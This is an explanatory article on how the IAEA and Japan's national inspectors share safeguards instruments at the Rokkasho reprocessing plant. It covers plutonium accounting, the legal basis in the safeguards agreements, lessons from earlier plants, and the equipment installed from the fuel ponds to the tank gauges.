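# Safeguards instruments shared by the IAEA and Japan at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant

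## The Rokkasho plant, its inspectors and the meaning of joint use

The Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant is in Aomori Prefecture, at the northern end of Japan's main island. Its owner and operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), plans to use it to recover plutonium and uranium from the spent fuel of power reactors. The plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium, according to the *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019) by the Nuclear Regulation Authority, Japan's nuclear regulator. It has not yet entered commercial operation, and the regulator still listed it as under construction at the end of 2025.

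Plutonium can fuel a reactor or a bomb, so inspectors from both the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Japanese state monitor the plant. The IAEA checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, and these checks are called safeguards. The two groups of inspectors use many of the same cameras, neutron counters and tank gauges, an arrangement known as joint use.

### What happens to the fuel

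The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines reprocessing as the separation of nuclear material from fission products, the radioactive fragments that build up in fuel inside a reactor. Fuel arrives at Rokkasho as long assemblies of metal tubes, which the operator unloads under water and keeps in ponds. Machines cut the assemblies into pieces, and acid dissolves the fuel out of the tubes. The solution then goes to the input accountability tank, where the operator makes the first accurate measurement of the plutonium. Extraction columns separate the plutonium and uranium from the waste. Finally, a conversion line inside sealed cabinets called glove boxes turns plutonium and uranium into a mixed oxide powder, which leaves in canisters.

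Each step brings the plutonium closer to a form usable in a weapon. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready would need one to three months to turn the plutonium in spent fuel into metal bomb components, but one to three weeks if it started from a pure compound or a mixed oxide. The radiation from spent fuel also gives it some protection by making it hard to handle, and inspectors can count whole assemblies. Once the shears have cut up the assemblies and the plutonium is in liquid and later powder, the only way to know how much is there is to measure it.

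Inspectors cannot reach the tanks in the most radioactive stages of the plant, which sit in shielded cells that JNFL closed before operation. Staff run these stages from outside, using pressure lines to measure liquid levels and pneumatic tubes to carry samples to the laboratories. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, give the site's distance from Vienna as another reason why inspectors came to rely so heavily on unattended instruments. Michael Ehinger worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States and Shirley Johnson was a consultant. Their report is the fullest public description of the equipment.

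### Accounting for plutonium

The basis of safeguards at any such plant is material accounting, which resembles checking a shop's books against the stock on its shelves. The operator divides the plant into areas and records what enters and leaves each one. From time to time it measures what is actually there. The gap between the books and the stock is called material unaccounted for, or MUF, and the IAEA glossary gives the formula:

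MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of all increases, Y the sum of all decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. Suppose an area starts with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 700 kg and sends out 690 kg. The book inventory is then 60 kg. If the operator finds 57 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

For fuel assemblies and other countable items, the MUF should be zero, and any other value suggests a mistake or a more serious problem. For liquids and powders, the IAEA expects a nonzero MUF, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the equipment. It therefore uses statistics to test whether the MUF is larger than the combined measurement errors can explain.

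All the figures in that formula come from the operator, so inspectors have to test them too. They remeasure a random sample of what the operator has declared and calculate the relative difference, (operator value − inspector value) ÷ operator value. Someone who stole plutonium could leave the books alone and hope that the gap passed for measurement error. They could also falsify the books, for instance by overstating how much plutonium went out with the waste, so that no gap appeared. The comparison with inspectors' measurements is meant to detect such false entries, and its accuracy is limited by the instruments the inspectors use.

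The size of Rokkasho makes all this much harder. The IAEA measures its task in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the IAEA cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive, with an allowance for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg, so the plant's yearly throughput comes to a thousand significant quantities. If the measurements carried an overall error of 1%, the uncertainty on a year's plutonium would be

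1% × 8,000 kg = 80 kg,

or ten significant quantities. The books could agree with the stock, within the error, while enough plutonium for ten bombs was missing.

The 1% is a round figure for illustration, not a measurement of the plant. Individual instruments can be far more accurate. Ehinger and Johnson report that during commissioning the gauges on the most important tanks measured volume to within 0.05%. But the mass of plutonium in a tank also depends on its concentration, which a laboratory has to determine from a sample, and some plutonium sits in pipes, pumps and evaporators where nobody can measure it directly. JNFL built scale models of the extraction columns and the plutonium evaporator to work out how to estimate their contents.

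Reducing the error to 0.1%, or 8 kg in 8 tonnes, would not be enough either. If errors are normally distributed, a loss must be about 3.3 times the standard deviation of the balance for inspectors to catch it 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. To catch the loss of one significant quantity over a year, the standard deviation would have to be about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the throughput.

Calculating the material balance more often helps up to a point. In a month of steady operation the plant would handle about 670 kg of plutonium, and 1% of that is less than 7 kg. Rokkasho's safeguards include frequent balances, with checks on the material in process about every ten days. But a thief could remove small amounts over a long period, and a gauge that always reads slightly low produces errors that add up over the year instead of cancelling out.

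Critics of the plant saw this early. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *Data*, a note by a Japanese anti-nuclear group on the country's plutonium stocks in 2004, points out that unexplained yearly differences below one significant quantity can add up to more than that over several years. It also compares the 259 kg of plutonium separated in 2004 at Tokai, Japan's older and smaller reprocessing plant, with the roughly 3.5 tonnes expected from test runs at Rokkasho, and concludes that the unexplained differences would grow too. According to the note, the Japanese government replied that accounting is not the only safeguard, since inspectors also use surveillance and seals.

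There is little disagreement about the weakness of accounting. Ehinger and Johnson write that it "was always recognized" that the available measurements could not statistically detect the diversion of one significant quantity from a commercial-scale plant. Views differ on how to respond. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American policy group, argues that plants with such large flows of plutonium will keep tempting anyone who wants a small secret stockpile, and that states should forbid them unless the assurances against diversion are highly credible. The IAEA and Japan chose to supplement the accounts with measures to show that the plant is running as the operator says. These include cameras on the transfer routes, radiation detectors that register passing canisters, and gauges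 that follow liquid from one tank to the next. A thief would then have to fool many instruments at once as well as falsify the accounts. Ehinger and Johnson count more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras, which is a lot of equipment for one inspectorate to buy, install and maintain, and would be even more if two inspectorates each needed their own set.

### Who has to know what

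JNFL must know how much plutonium it holds, and where, to run the plant. Japanese law also requires it to keep accounts, report them and accept inspections. Everyone else checks its operator declaration, the formal statement of what it holds or has moved.

The Japan Safeguards Office (JSGO), part of the Nuclear Regulation Authority since 2013, is responsible for safeguards on behalf of the Japanese state. It collects the operators' reports, sends them to the IAEA through the foreign ministry, and coordinates inspections between the parties. The Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC) does most of the practical work. It is a foundation that the government has designated to process the reports, inspect the plants and analyse samples. The center's *Role of the NMCC* describes the Authority as the regulator and the NMCC as the implementer. In a June 2026 brochure, the NMCC reports a staff of 174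 and an annual budget of 4.1 billion yen.

In 2025, the Nuclear Regulation Authority counted 717 person-days of national inspection at Japan's three reprocessing facilities, 711 by NMCC inspectors and 6 by JSGO inspectors. This was more than a third of all national inspection work in the country, even though neither Rokkasho nor Tokai was in commercial production that year. The three facilities still held about 30.7 tonnes of plutonium in all forms.

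The national inspectors must establish whether the operator's figures are right. The NMCC compares them with its own laboratory results, examines any MUF that the operator reports and checks that the plant's actual measurement errors stay within the limits stated in its design information. The Authority uses such work across the country to reach a yearly finding. For 2025, it found that Japan's licensees had properly accounted for and controlled all nuclear material.

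The IAEA cannot adopt that finding as its own, because its job is to determine whether Japan itself has diverted material. The national inspectors would work against a company that cheated alone, but they and the company might both be helping if the state were cheating. The NMCC is legally a non-governmental body, but it takes its instructions from JSGO and most of its money from the government, so for the IAEA's purposes it is part of the state under inspection. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009), a presentation by an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and an IAEA official, says that a partner who shares equipment "must be viewed as a potential adversary" unless the IAEA's Director General directs otherwise. The IAEA therefore needs an independent conclusion that it can defend without relying on the honesty of the state or the operator.

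### Why share, and what sharing means

Even so, both inspectorates check the same declaration by the same company. NMCC inspectors inspect at the same time as the IAEA's, and at Rokkasho the two meet daily with JSGO. To find the level in a tank, both need the pressure in the same tube. A second set of gauges would cost money, take up room in a crowded building and need servicing near radioactive equipment. Tolk and Zendel list savings, lower radiation exposure and a lighter burden on the operator among the reasons to share. They add that equipment provided by the state or the operator may yield data that the IAEA could not otherwise obtain. The IAEA's agreement with Japan also requires it to make full use of the national system and avoid duplicating its work.

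Joint use means that the IAEA and at least one other party, which may be the state, the operator or both, use the same instrument or its data. The IAEA glossary has a narrower term, joint-use equipment, for devices the IAEA has authorised for sharing in a specific case. A joint-use arrangement is the set of documents that govern the sharing, including the procedures for the equipment and any further measures the IAEA needs to keep its conclusions independent.

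Parties that share equipment in this sense can have unequal rights to it. Under the usual terms, as Tolk and Zendel describe them, the equipment stays under seal, the other party may touch it only when the IAEA is present, and some of the data may never reach that party. Sharing also leaves open the stage at which the users start to work separately. At the laboratory they run together inside the plant, the IAEA and the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC) analyse samples independently, according to the NMCC's *Missions of the NMCC*. The Nuclear Regulation Authority says that they analyse them "jointly or independently" and evaluate the results independently, which would mean that they can draw separate conclusions from the same measurement.

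How much the IAEA has to take on trust depends on who owns an instrument and who else uses it. The equipment list appended to Ehinger and Johnson's report includes four different arrangements.

The IAEA does not share some of its equipment. To check bottles of uranium product, its inspector picks bottles at random, sets up a portable radiation detector and a scale, and takes the readings while the operator's staff move the bottles. This is the only measuring system on the list marked as not for joint use, and it measures uranium, which would need much more processing than plutonium before it could be used in a weapon.

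More often, the IAEA and the state share an instrument that the operator does not use. One example is the counter that checks finished canisters of mixed oxide. The operator delivers a canister, which goes into a shielded enclosure where neutron and gamma detectors measure its contents and a camera reads its number. The two inspectorates can then compare the measurement with the operator's figure.

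Other instruments serve the operator as well as the inspectors. On the glove boxes of the conversion line, 142 neutron detectors estimate how much plutonium is inside as the powder moves through. All three parties use this system. The inspectors' check therefore relies on a device that also gives the operator information, so the order in which the parties see its readings matters.

In the fourth situation, the sensor belongs to the operator, and inspectors receive a copy of its signal. JNFL has pressure gauges and other sensors on 80 process vessels that are less important to safeguards. A splitter sends each signal to the operator and to the inspectorates' cabinet, which passes it to the inspectors' computer. Copying a signal is cheap, but the copy is no more reliable than the operator's sensor. On the 12 vessels that matter most, the IAEA and the state have their own gauges, connected to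 the same pressure lines.

Some equipment at the plant doesn't fit any one of these descriptions. For example, JNFL owns the network of tubes that carries samples to the laboratory, but the IAEA and Japan modified it, and the inspectors added their own detectors to track each sample bottle.

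## 1977 to 1992: why the IAEA and Japan chose to share instruments

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, is the template for these safeguards agreements. Two of its paragraphs govern how far the IAEA may rely on a state's own inspectors. Paragraph 7 requires the state to run a system to account for and control its nuclear material, and requires that the IAEA be able to verify the system's findings, partly through independent measurements. Paragraph 31 requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's system and avoid unnecessarily duplicating its work.

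The IAEA would breach paragraph 31 if it measured everything again, and paragraph 7 if it simply accepted the state's results. The template does not specify how much independent measurement is enough. It requires only that the IAEA take "due account" of how technically effective the state's system is.

### What Japan's agreement added

Japan ratified the treaty in June 1976 and signed its safeguards agreement in March 1977. The IAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1977), or INFCIRC/255, entered into force on 2 December that year. Much of it follows the template word for word, but the passages on the national system differ.

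The most important change is in Article 3, which requires Japan's system to include "independent verification" of nuclear material. Paragraph 7 of the template does not require this of a state. Japan therefore undertook to keep good accounts and also to check the material itself. From then on, two inspectorates had to verify the same plutonium, which was bound to raise the question of whether they needed two sets of instruments. Article 4 also makes the duty to avoid duplication mutual, whereas the template places it on the IAEA alone.

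Under Article 2 of the agreement's Protocol, which sets out the practical rules, the IAEA must treat Japan no less favourably than any other state or group of states, provided that Japan's national system is as independent and technically effective as theirs. The obvious group was the European Community, which had its own nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, so Japan had a strong reason to build an inspectorate that could do real measurements.

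Under Article 13, the two inspectorates inspect at the same time, and the IAEA's inspectors work by observing Japan's inspectors whenever the IAEA can achieve its purposes that way. However, the IAEA can list in advance activities it will carry out itself, and it can step in during an inspection if it finds this essential and urgent and could not have foreseen the need. Japan tells the IAEA in advance which items Japanese inspectors will check, so that the IAEA can choose by statistical sampling which inspections to attend. Afterwards, Japan gives the IAEA its inspectors' working papers for the inspections the IAEA attended and reports on the others.

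In *The national system of safeguards* (1985), T. Haginoya, then executive director of the NMCC, wrote that IAEA inspectors could work by observing Japan's inspectors in the arrangement's first years because Japan's technical criteria were more or less the same as the IAEA's. If Japan had aimed to detect only much larger losses, the IAEA could not have learned what it needed to know by watching Japan's inspectors.

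The Protocol also set up a Joint Committee of the Japanese government and the IAEA to review how the agreement is working, discuss estimates of inspection effort and examine new safeguards techniques. The NMCC reports that the committee now meets once a year at the level of the IAEA's Deputy Director General, with plenary and working groups below it. Japan began a support programme for IAEA safeguards in 1981, which was carrying out 29 tasks by 1987, according to *Some thoughts on interface between international safeguards and facility operation*. The two Japanese organisations that did most of this work were also the two that the IAEA inspected most heavily, so years before Rokkasho, some of the expertise behind the inspectors' equipment came from the organisations under inspection.

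### Whether the law requires shared equipment

Tolk and Zendel list paragraphs 7 and 31 of the template as a "legal commitment" behind joint use. Their quotation stops at "unnecessary duplication", but the sentence in paragraph 31 goes on to specify duplication of the state's "accounting and control activities". Neither the template's two paragraphs nor Japan's agreement and Protocol require the sharing of instruments. Two inspectorates can avoid repeating each other's activities in other ways, such as dividing the work or having the IAEA remeasure only a random sample. The duty to avoid duplication also covers only what is unnecessary, so the IAEA can argue for a second detector if it needs one to reach an independent conclusion.

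Other articles protect the IAEA's right to measure for itself. Article 74 allows it to make independent measurements of all the nuclear material under the agreement and to check that measuring instruments work and are correctly calibrated. Article 75 allows it to arrange to use its own equipment. But it can install that equipment only if Japan agrees and the two sides write this into the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed rules that accompany the agreement. The same applies to seals. Because most of the useful instruments at Rokkasho are permanent fixtures, this condition gave Japan a say in almost everything the IAEA wanted to build there. It hardly matters at a plant where inspectors can carry a detector in and out.

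Article 88 comes closest to providing for joint use. It requires Japan to help IAEA inspectors use equipment available in the country when the inspectors need it, but it does not require the IAEA to ask for that help.

The texts therefore permit sharing without requiring it. They do put pressure on the IAEA to economise, and sharing is one way to do so. Article 7 calls for the best possible cost-effectiveness and for instruments at selected points in the flow of material. Article 5 rules out undue interference in the running of plants. Article 80 limits the number of routine inspections, and for a plant that handles plutonium the limit is

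maximum effort = 30 × √E person-days a year,

where E is the plant's inventory or its annual throughput, whichever is greater, in kilograms of plutonium. (Uranium counts too, at a heavy discount.) A person-day is up to eight hours of access by one inspector. A plant with a throughput of 1,000 kg could receive about 950 person-days a year. For the 8,000 kg planned at Rokkasho, the limit is about 2,700. Eight times the plutonium thus permits less than three times the inspection, so the IAEA had to get more out of each inspector's day as plants grew. Unattended instruments do that, whether or not anyone shares them.

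The best legal argument for sharing is probably the Protocol's rule on observation. When an IAEA inspector stands beside a Japanese inspector and watches a gauge, the two inspectorates are already relying on one measurement. If an unattended detector replaces the Japanese inspector, the IAEA has nobody to observe, and the nearest equivalent is for both inspectorates to receive the detector's output. On this reading, joint use extended an accepted practice to automated plants. However, receiving a data file does not give inspectors the chance they have in person to notice that something looks wrong and ask for another measurement. The Subsidiary Arrangements for individual plants are confidential, so the public record does not show whether any of them made sharing compulsory at Rokkasho.

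### What inspectors learned at earlier plants

The IAEA had relied on other people's instruments since its first inspection of a reprocessing plant, in 1969 at West Valley in New York State. According to Ehinger and Johnson, its inspectors mostly watched the operator's staff take measurements and wrote down their own readings from the same instruments. They copied this from the power companies that sent fuel to West Valley, which employed agents to witness the important measurements because the results decided how much plutonium each company would be credited with. Some of these agents also sent diluted samples to their own laboratories, a practice the IAEA later adopted. For Ehinger and Johnson, the main lesson was that inspectors needed more measurements of their own.

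The plant at Karlsruhe in West Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990, was harder to inspect. It was small, producing about 300 kg of plutonium a year, but it ran continuously, and the IAEA kept inspectors on duty or on call around the clock. The operator monitored its tanks with strip-chart recorders, which draw a line on a moving roll of paper. Inspectors chose 25 tanks and copied the events from their charts by hand. They used this record several times to resolve a discrepancy or confirm what the operator had declared.

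Nobody had authenticated these data, but inspectors had confidence in them because forging them would have taken so much work. Liquid that leaves one tank has to arrive in another, so an operator who wanted to hide a transfer would have had to falsify several charts by hand and make their times and volumes match. Inspectors who knew the plant could also see at a glance from the charts what each part of it was doing. Ehinger and Johnson consider Karlsruhe more transparent in this respect than later plants, where inspectors had to search databases.

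This reasoning was sound for Karlsruhe but does not apply well to Rokkasho. It depended on records made with pen on paper. Once sensors feed a computer, a program can generate 25 consistent false records as easily as a single one. The reasoning also assumed a dishonest company with limited means, whereas the IAEA has to consider a state that helps the company. Process data would also matter more at Rokkasho than the charts did at Karlsruhe, because an illustrative error of 1% makes a year's plutonium uncertain by 80 kg at Rokkasho, compared with 3 kg at Karlsruhe.

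At Karlsruhe, the IAEA also learned that an instrument can give a misleading result even when nobody has tampered with it. Its inspectors discovered that the operator was filtering samples before analysing them. The filter removed small particles of undissolved fuel, so the analysis missed any plutonium they contained. The IAEA thought this contributed to the difference between the amount of plutonium that reactors had shipped and the amount that the plant had measured on arrival. Authentication would not have helped, because the laboratory's figures were genuine, so the inspectors had to know how the operator prepared the samples.

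At Tokai, which began operating in 1978, safeguards had to be added to a plant that was already built. A 1977 joint statement on reprocessing by Japan and the United States led to TASTEX, a programme in which the two countries, France and the IAEA tested safeguards techniques at the plant until 1981. *Experiences of Safeguards Technology Development in JAEA* (Tomikawa, 2016) lists the programme's 13 tasks, from underwater cameras to a device that measures plutonium concentration with X-rays. One task replaced the water-filled pressure gauges on the accountability tanks with more accurate electronic ones. The plant later received a system that followed the solution from tank to tank. One sealed box held the device that turned pressure into an electric signal, and another held the computer that collected the data. The tubes leading into the tanks remained part of the plant.

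These additions did not make up for the plant's design. In 1987 the IAEA started a 28-item improvement plan for Tokai, which took about ten years. Ehinger and Johnson write that the IAEA did not understand the plant's operations well enough and had had almost no influence on its design. Some of the early additions were unusable and others inadequate. Ehinger and Johnson call installing data lines in a finished plant "nearly impossible". The inspectors also wanted a system that could take samples unattended, but the idea was dropped because fitting one would have been too intrusive and expensive.

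Ehinger and Johnson conclude from Tokai that designers should leave room for inspectors to make their own measurements of the solution in the tanks. If that is impossible, inspectors must at least be able to authenticate the operator's system. They also want the operator and inspectors to share one system for calibrating tanks. However, they wrote this in 2009, after years of work on Rokkasho, and later events may have partly shaped their view of Tokai.

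### The case for sharing

The IAEA began work on the planned Rokkasho plant in 1987. By then there were several reasons to share instruments, some for sharing with the Japanese inspectors and others for using the operator's equipment.

Sharing instruments could save money. Suppose an instrument costs *c*, and making it safe to share costs an extra *a* for additional seals, encryption and testing. An instrument that belongs to the IAEA alone also needs protection, because it stands in someone else's building, so *a* covers only the protection that sharing adds. Two separate instruments cost 2*c* and a shared one costs *c* + *a*, so sharing is cheaper if *a* is less than *c*. The same comparison applies if the operator already has a suitable sensor and the IAEA must choose between authenticating it and installing another. Both inspectorates had something to gain, because each side pays its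 own expenses under Article 15 of the agreement. The IAEA also pays for any extra measurements its inspectors request.

Space was the stronger reason to use the operator's equipment. Every additional pressure line into a shielded cell takes up room in the wall and has to be included in the design before construction. Spending more would not solve this problem, so even people who would have preferred separate instruments accepted some sharing.

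Access was also becoming harder. In 1985 Haginoya complained that automation kept inspectors away from the material they had to verify, and that frequent visits to plutonium were hazardous. Yet a larger plant needs more verification. Inspectors also can't operate the plant themselves. Under Article 87 of the agreement, they have to ask the operator to move a canister or stir a tank, and they must not delay the plant's work. Two inspectorates with separate instruments might therefore have to make the same request twice.

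Instruments that run without an inspector reduce the radiation dose to staff. Sharing them reduces it further, because one set needs fewer visits for repair and calibration than two. But most of the reduction comes from leaving the instruments unattended, and the IAEA would have had that benefit with its own equipment.

For the operator, sharing meant less equipment to accommodate and fewer interruptions. Tomikawa, who works for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, the current owner of the Tokai plant, writes that, amid international negotiations, the agency developed safeguards technology mainly to make its own plants easier to run. *六ヶ所再処理工場の保障措置* (2007), an entry on Rokkasho's safeguards in ATOMICA, the same agency's online encyclopedia, likewise says that the state and the IAEA share systems there to affect the plant as little as possible.

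According to the entry, the safeguards system cut the inspection workload to nearly a third of what Tokai's methods would have required at Rokkasho. That figure covers the whole system, including automatic data collection and unattended measurement, so it does not show how much of the saving came from sharing. Tolk and Zendel call sharing "the only viable solution" for automated plants. But they also warn in the same presentation that the extra authentication may cost more than separate equipment would, in which case there would be much less reason to share.

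### LASCAR's advice

No one had yet designed safeguards for a commercial plant of Rokkasho's size, and other governments doubted that the IAEA could do it. Japan paid for an international forum to advise the agency, called LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing), which met from 1988 to 1992. Its members came from France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and from Euratom and the IAEA. Kurihara counts 19 plenary and working group sessions in *The Conclusions of the LASCAR Forum* (1992). The forum's main conclusion was that techniques suitable for safeguarding such plants already existed.

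Japan, the state under inspection, provided much of the forum's money, and the nuclear industry took part. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament, the British delegation usually consisted of one official and two industry representatives. Members like these had good reasons to want safeguards that were cheap and caused little disruption, so it is significant that the forum put independence first on the question of instruments.

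The IAEA published the forum's conclusions as the *Report of the Lascar Forum* (1992). According to Ehinger and Johnson's summary, the forum preferred independent measurement and surveillance systems. It accepted that a lack of resources and space could make it desirable, and sometimes unavoidable, for the IAEA to use the operator's instruments, provided they were properly authenticated. It recommended independent cameras and seals wherever possible. It also proposed a laboratory for the inspectorates at the plant, to save the time and expense of shipping samples.

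Later in the same report, however, Ehinger and Johnson write that LASCAR recommended joint-use systems, "and preferably operator systems", to save money and space and to get round the limits on access. This would make sharing the first choice instead of a fallback. The earlier version is more likely to be accurate, because it appears in their list of the forum's findings and Johnson and Ehinger (2010) repeat it almost word for word in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*. The later version comes in a passage about the difficulties that sharing caused at Rokkasho. It may reflect how the project applied the advice in a building that had no room for the preferred independent instruments.

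In either version, the forum rejected the approach used at Karlsruhe, where inspectors trusted the operator's readings because it would be hard to fake many of them at once. Authentication also determined whether sharing would save money, and according to Ehinger and Johnson, some of the measures LASCAR recommended cost more than its members had expected.

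## 1991 to 2006: which instruments were installed and who used each one

The IAEA opened a project office for Rokkasho in 1991, and JNFL began building the plant in April 1993. By the time JNFL started test runs with spent fuel in March 2006, inspectors had equipment at every stage from the fuel ponds to the product stores.

JNFL itself proposed the outline of this system. Fujimaki (2006), a JNFL employee, compared it with the layers of protection in a nuclear plant's safety system in *六ヶ所再処理工場の保障措置システム*, a paper for a panel of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission. Yearly accounting formed the base, with frequent balances, cameras and seals on top. The company added instruments to confirm that liquid and powder were moving as declared. Kikuchi and Masuda of the NMCC also thought that frequent balances would not be enough. In *A consideration about Solution Monitoring application*, they expected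 the balances to reveal an abrupt loss of 8 kg of plutonium in a month, but doubted that they would reveal a slow loss.

JNFL sent an expert to join the IAEA's team in Vienna at no cost to the agency, which Ehinger and Johnson say made communication quicker and clearer. *Collaboration Between the IAEA, Japan State Authorities, and JNFL* (Johnson, Iwamoto and colleagues, 2016) argues that the project could not have reached an agreed result without close collaboration between the parties. Its authors include staff of the IAEA, the NMCC and JNFL, so they were partly judging their own organisations' work. The collaboration must also have given JNFL, the company under inspection, detailed knowledge of the inspectors' equipment.

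Despite early contact, the plant was not designed around the inspectors' needs. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the IAEA saw preliminary designs in good time but could not yet state its requirements, and JNFL's contracts made later changes very difficult. Fujimaki is more positive, writing that the LASCAR discussions allowed JNFL to set aside space for a laboratory and radiation detectors. Both accounts may be right, since a designer can leave room for a detector without knowing how inspectors will protect its signal.

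### The equipment and its users

Ehinger and Johnson's appendix lists the main equipment in 19 entries. The table below puts them roughly in the order material moves through the plant.

| Stage | System | Purpose | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel ponds | Spent fuel verification | Counts arriving assemblies and watches the ponds | IAEA, state |
| Shearing | Head-end verification | Follows assemblies to the shears and waste drums on their way out | IAEA, state |
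| Shearing | Hulls measurement | Estimates the plutonium left in the cut metal tubes | IAEA, state, operator |
| Liquid process | Tank monitoring, type 1 | Measures liquid in the 12 most important vessels | IAEA, state |
| Liquid process | Tank monitoring, type 2 | Follows liquid in 80 other vessels | IAEA, state, operator |
| Liquid process | Solution monitoring software | Evaluates data from both tank systems | IAEA inspectors |
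| Liquid process | Sampling authentication | Tracks inspectors' samples | IAEA, state |
| Powder line | Plutonium inventory measurement | Estimates the plutonium in the glove boxes | IAEA, state, operator |
| Powder line | Temporary canister verification | Measures powder in short-term storage | IAEA, state |
| Mixed oxide product | Canister assay | Measures the plutonium in finished canisters | IAEA, state |
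| Mixed oxide product | Canister scale | Weighs the canisters | IAEA, state |
| Mixed oxide product | Passage detectors | Follow canisters to the store | IAEA, state |
| Mixed oxide product | Store surveillance | Watches the stored canisters | IAEA, state |
| Uranium product | Bottle verification | Weighs bottles and measures enrichment | IAEA |
| Uranium product | Store surveillance | Watches the stored bottles | IAEA, state |
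| Waste | Vitrified canister assay | Measures plutonium in glass waste | IAEA, state |
| Waste | Crate assay A | Measures plutonium in waste crates | IAEA, state, operator |
| Waste | Crate assay B | Measures small amounts of separated plutonium in crates | IAEA, state, operator |
| Waste | Gamma spectrometry | Measures plutonium in waste drums | IAEA, state |

The IAEA and the state share 12 of these systems, and they share five more with the operator. Three of those five measure waste, which should contain little plutonium. Only the IAEA uses the uranium bottle equipment, and the remaining entry is evaluation software.

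Counting the appendix's entries understates JNFL's role, however, because the other two systems it uses cover 80 vessels and the whole powder line. The sampling system also uses JNFL's tubes and runs at JNFL's command, although the appendix lists only the IAEA and the state as its users. The appendix is also incomplete. The whole plant has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 cameras, but the appendix lists only about 50 cameras.

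Ehinger and Johnson's appendix gives the users of most systems but names an owner for only a few. JNFL owns the sampling network, the gauges on the 80 less important vessels and some cameras near the shears. The IAEA owns the gauges on the 12 most important vessels, according to *Hardware and Software Upgrade for the Solution Measurement and Monitor System* (Plenteda, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2014). Japan's inspectors therefore receive data from IAEA-owned instruments.

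### From the ponds to the shears

The operator lifts fuel assemblies out of their transport casks under water and moves them one at a time through one of two narrow canals. At peak, about 1,000 could arrive in 90 days, too many for inspectors to watch in person. *Integrated Monitoring and Reviewing Systems for the Rokkasho Spent Fuel Receipt* (Yokota, Ishikawa and colleagues, 1998) describes the equipment used instead. Each canal has four detector assemblies, each with a gamma detector and a neutron detector. Spent fuel sets off both, but used metal parts, which also pass through the canals, give off gamma rays and no neutrons. The detectors stand at different points along the canal, so the order in which they respond shows which way the fuel is moving.

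Six underwater cameras show whether the casks leave empty and whether anyone is shielding the detectors. Another 12 cover the ponds from above, with two cameras viewing each area from opposite sides. When fuel passes a detector, the camera in the canal starts recording five frames a second instead of one every three minutes. Software then compares the times of the radiation signal, the video and the operator's declaration, and checks the declared direction against the measured one. Inspectors can concentrate on the movements that do not match.

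The operator, JNFL, does not use this system, but it helped develop the review software that checks its own declarations. Yokota and colleagues write that JNFL developed the software with the NMCC, the IAEA, Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States and Japan's Atomic Energy Bureau, which was then responsible for national inspections.

From the ponds, the fuel goes to the shears, where the inspectorates use four devices that combine a camera with radiation detectors and reach through the walls into the shielded cells. *Integrated head-end and verification system (IHVS) at RRP*, a paper from the NMCC and Los Alamos, explains that each device sits inside a tube that protects it from contamination. Inspectors need a closer view to read an assembly's serial number, so they depend on two of the operator's cameras on each line, which Ehinger and Johnson describe as unauthenticated. A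 forged picture could mislead inspectors about which assembly had gone into the shears, but their own detectors would still show that one had gone in.

After the acid has dissolved the fuel, the cut tubes, called hulls, still hold a little plutonium. The inspectors' system does not measure it directly. It counts neutrons from curium-244, a radioactive element that forms in reactor fuel, and converts the result:

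plutonium in hulls = curium in hulls × (plutonium ÷ curium in the dissolved fuel)

The curium-to-plutonium ratio comes from laboratory analysis of the solution. The method assumes that the fuel left in the hulls has the same ratio, but Ehinger and Johnson, discussing Tokai, note that specialists were still debating this assumption. If the fuel in the hulls contained 10% less curium per gram of plutonium than the solution, the system would underestimate the plutonium in the hulls by 10%.

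Sources differ on whose detectors these are. Ehinger and Johnson describe three neutron counters on each line that are independent of the operator, which measures the hulls by another method. Fujimaki writes that the inspectors received some of the detectors that JNFL had installed. According to ATOMICA, the inspectors use part of the signal from JNFL's monitor, but ATOMICA cites Fujimaki's paper, so it may not be separate evidence. JNFL may have supplied counters that the inspectors then ran by themselves.

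### Pressure gauges on the tanks

The dissolved fuel moves through a long series of tanks. To find out how much liquid a tank holds, the plant blows air slowly down a thin tube, called a dip tube, that ends near the bottom. The air has to push against the weight of the liquid, so its pressure rises with the level. A second tube that ends higher up makes it possible to calculate the density as well. If P₁ is the pressure in the lower tube, P₂ the pressure in the upper tube, P₀ the pressure above the liquid, d the vertical distance between the two tube ends and g the acceleration due to gravity, then

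density = (P₁ − P₂) ÷ (g × d)

height of liquid = (P₁ − P₀) ÷ (g × density)

If the tube ends are 0.5 m apart and their pressures differ by 6,000 pascals, the liquid's density is about 1,220 kg per cubic metre. At that density, if the pressure in the lower tube is 24,000 pascals higher than in the space above the liquid, the liquid's surface is 2 m above the end of that tube.

JNFL cannot change the readings of the IAEA's gauges on the 12 most important vessels by adjusting its own instruments. But the gauges are connected to dip tubes that belong to the plant, and a fault in a tube affects every gauge connected to it. This happened at the input accountability tank, where the designers had put sheaths around the dip tubes to hold them steady while the tank was stirred. During commissioning, air bubbles collected under the sheaths and the gauges gave wrong readings. JNFL cut the sheaths away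 at the IAEA's request, which took a lot of time and money. The Japanese side had built an exact copy of the tank before installing the real one, but this did not prevent the problem.

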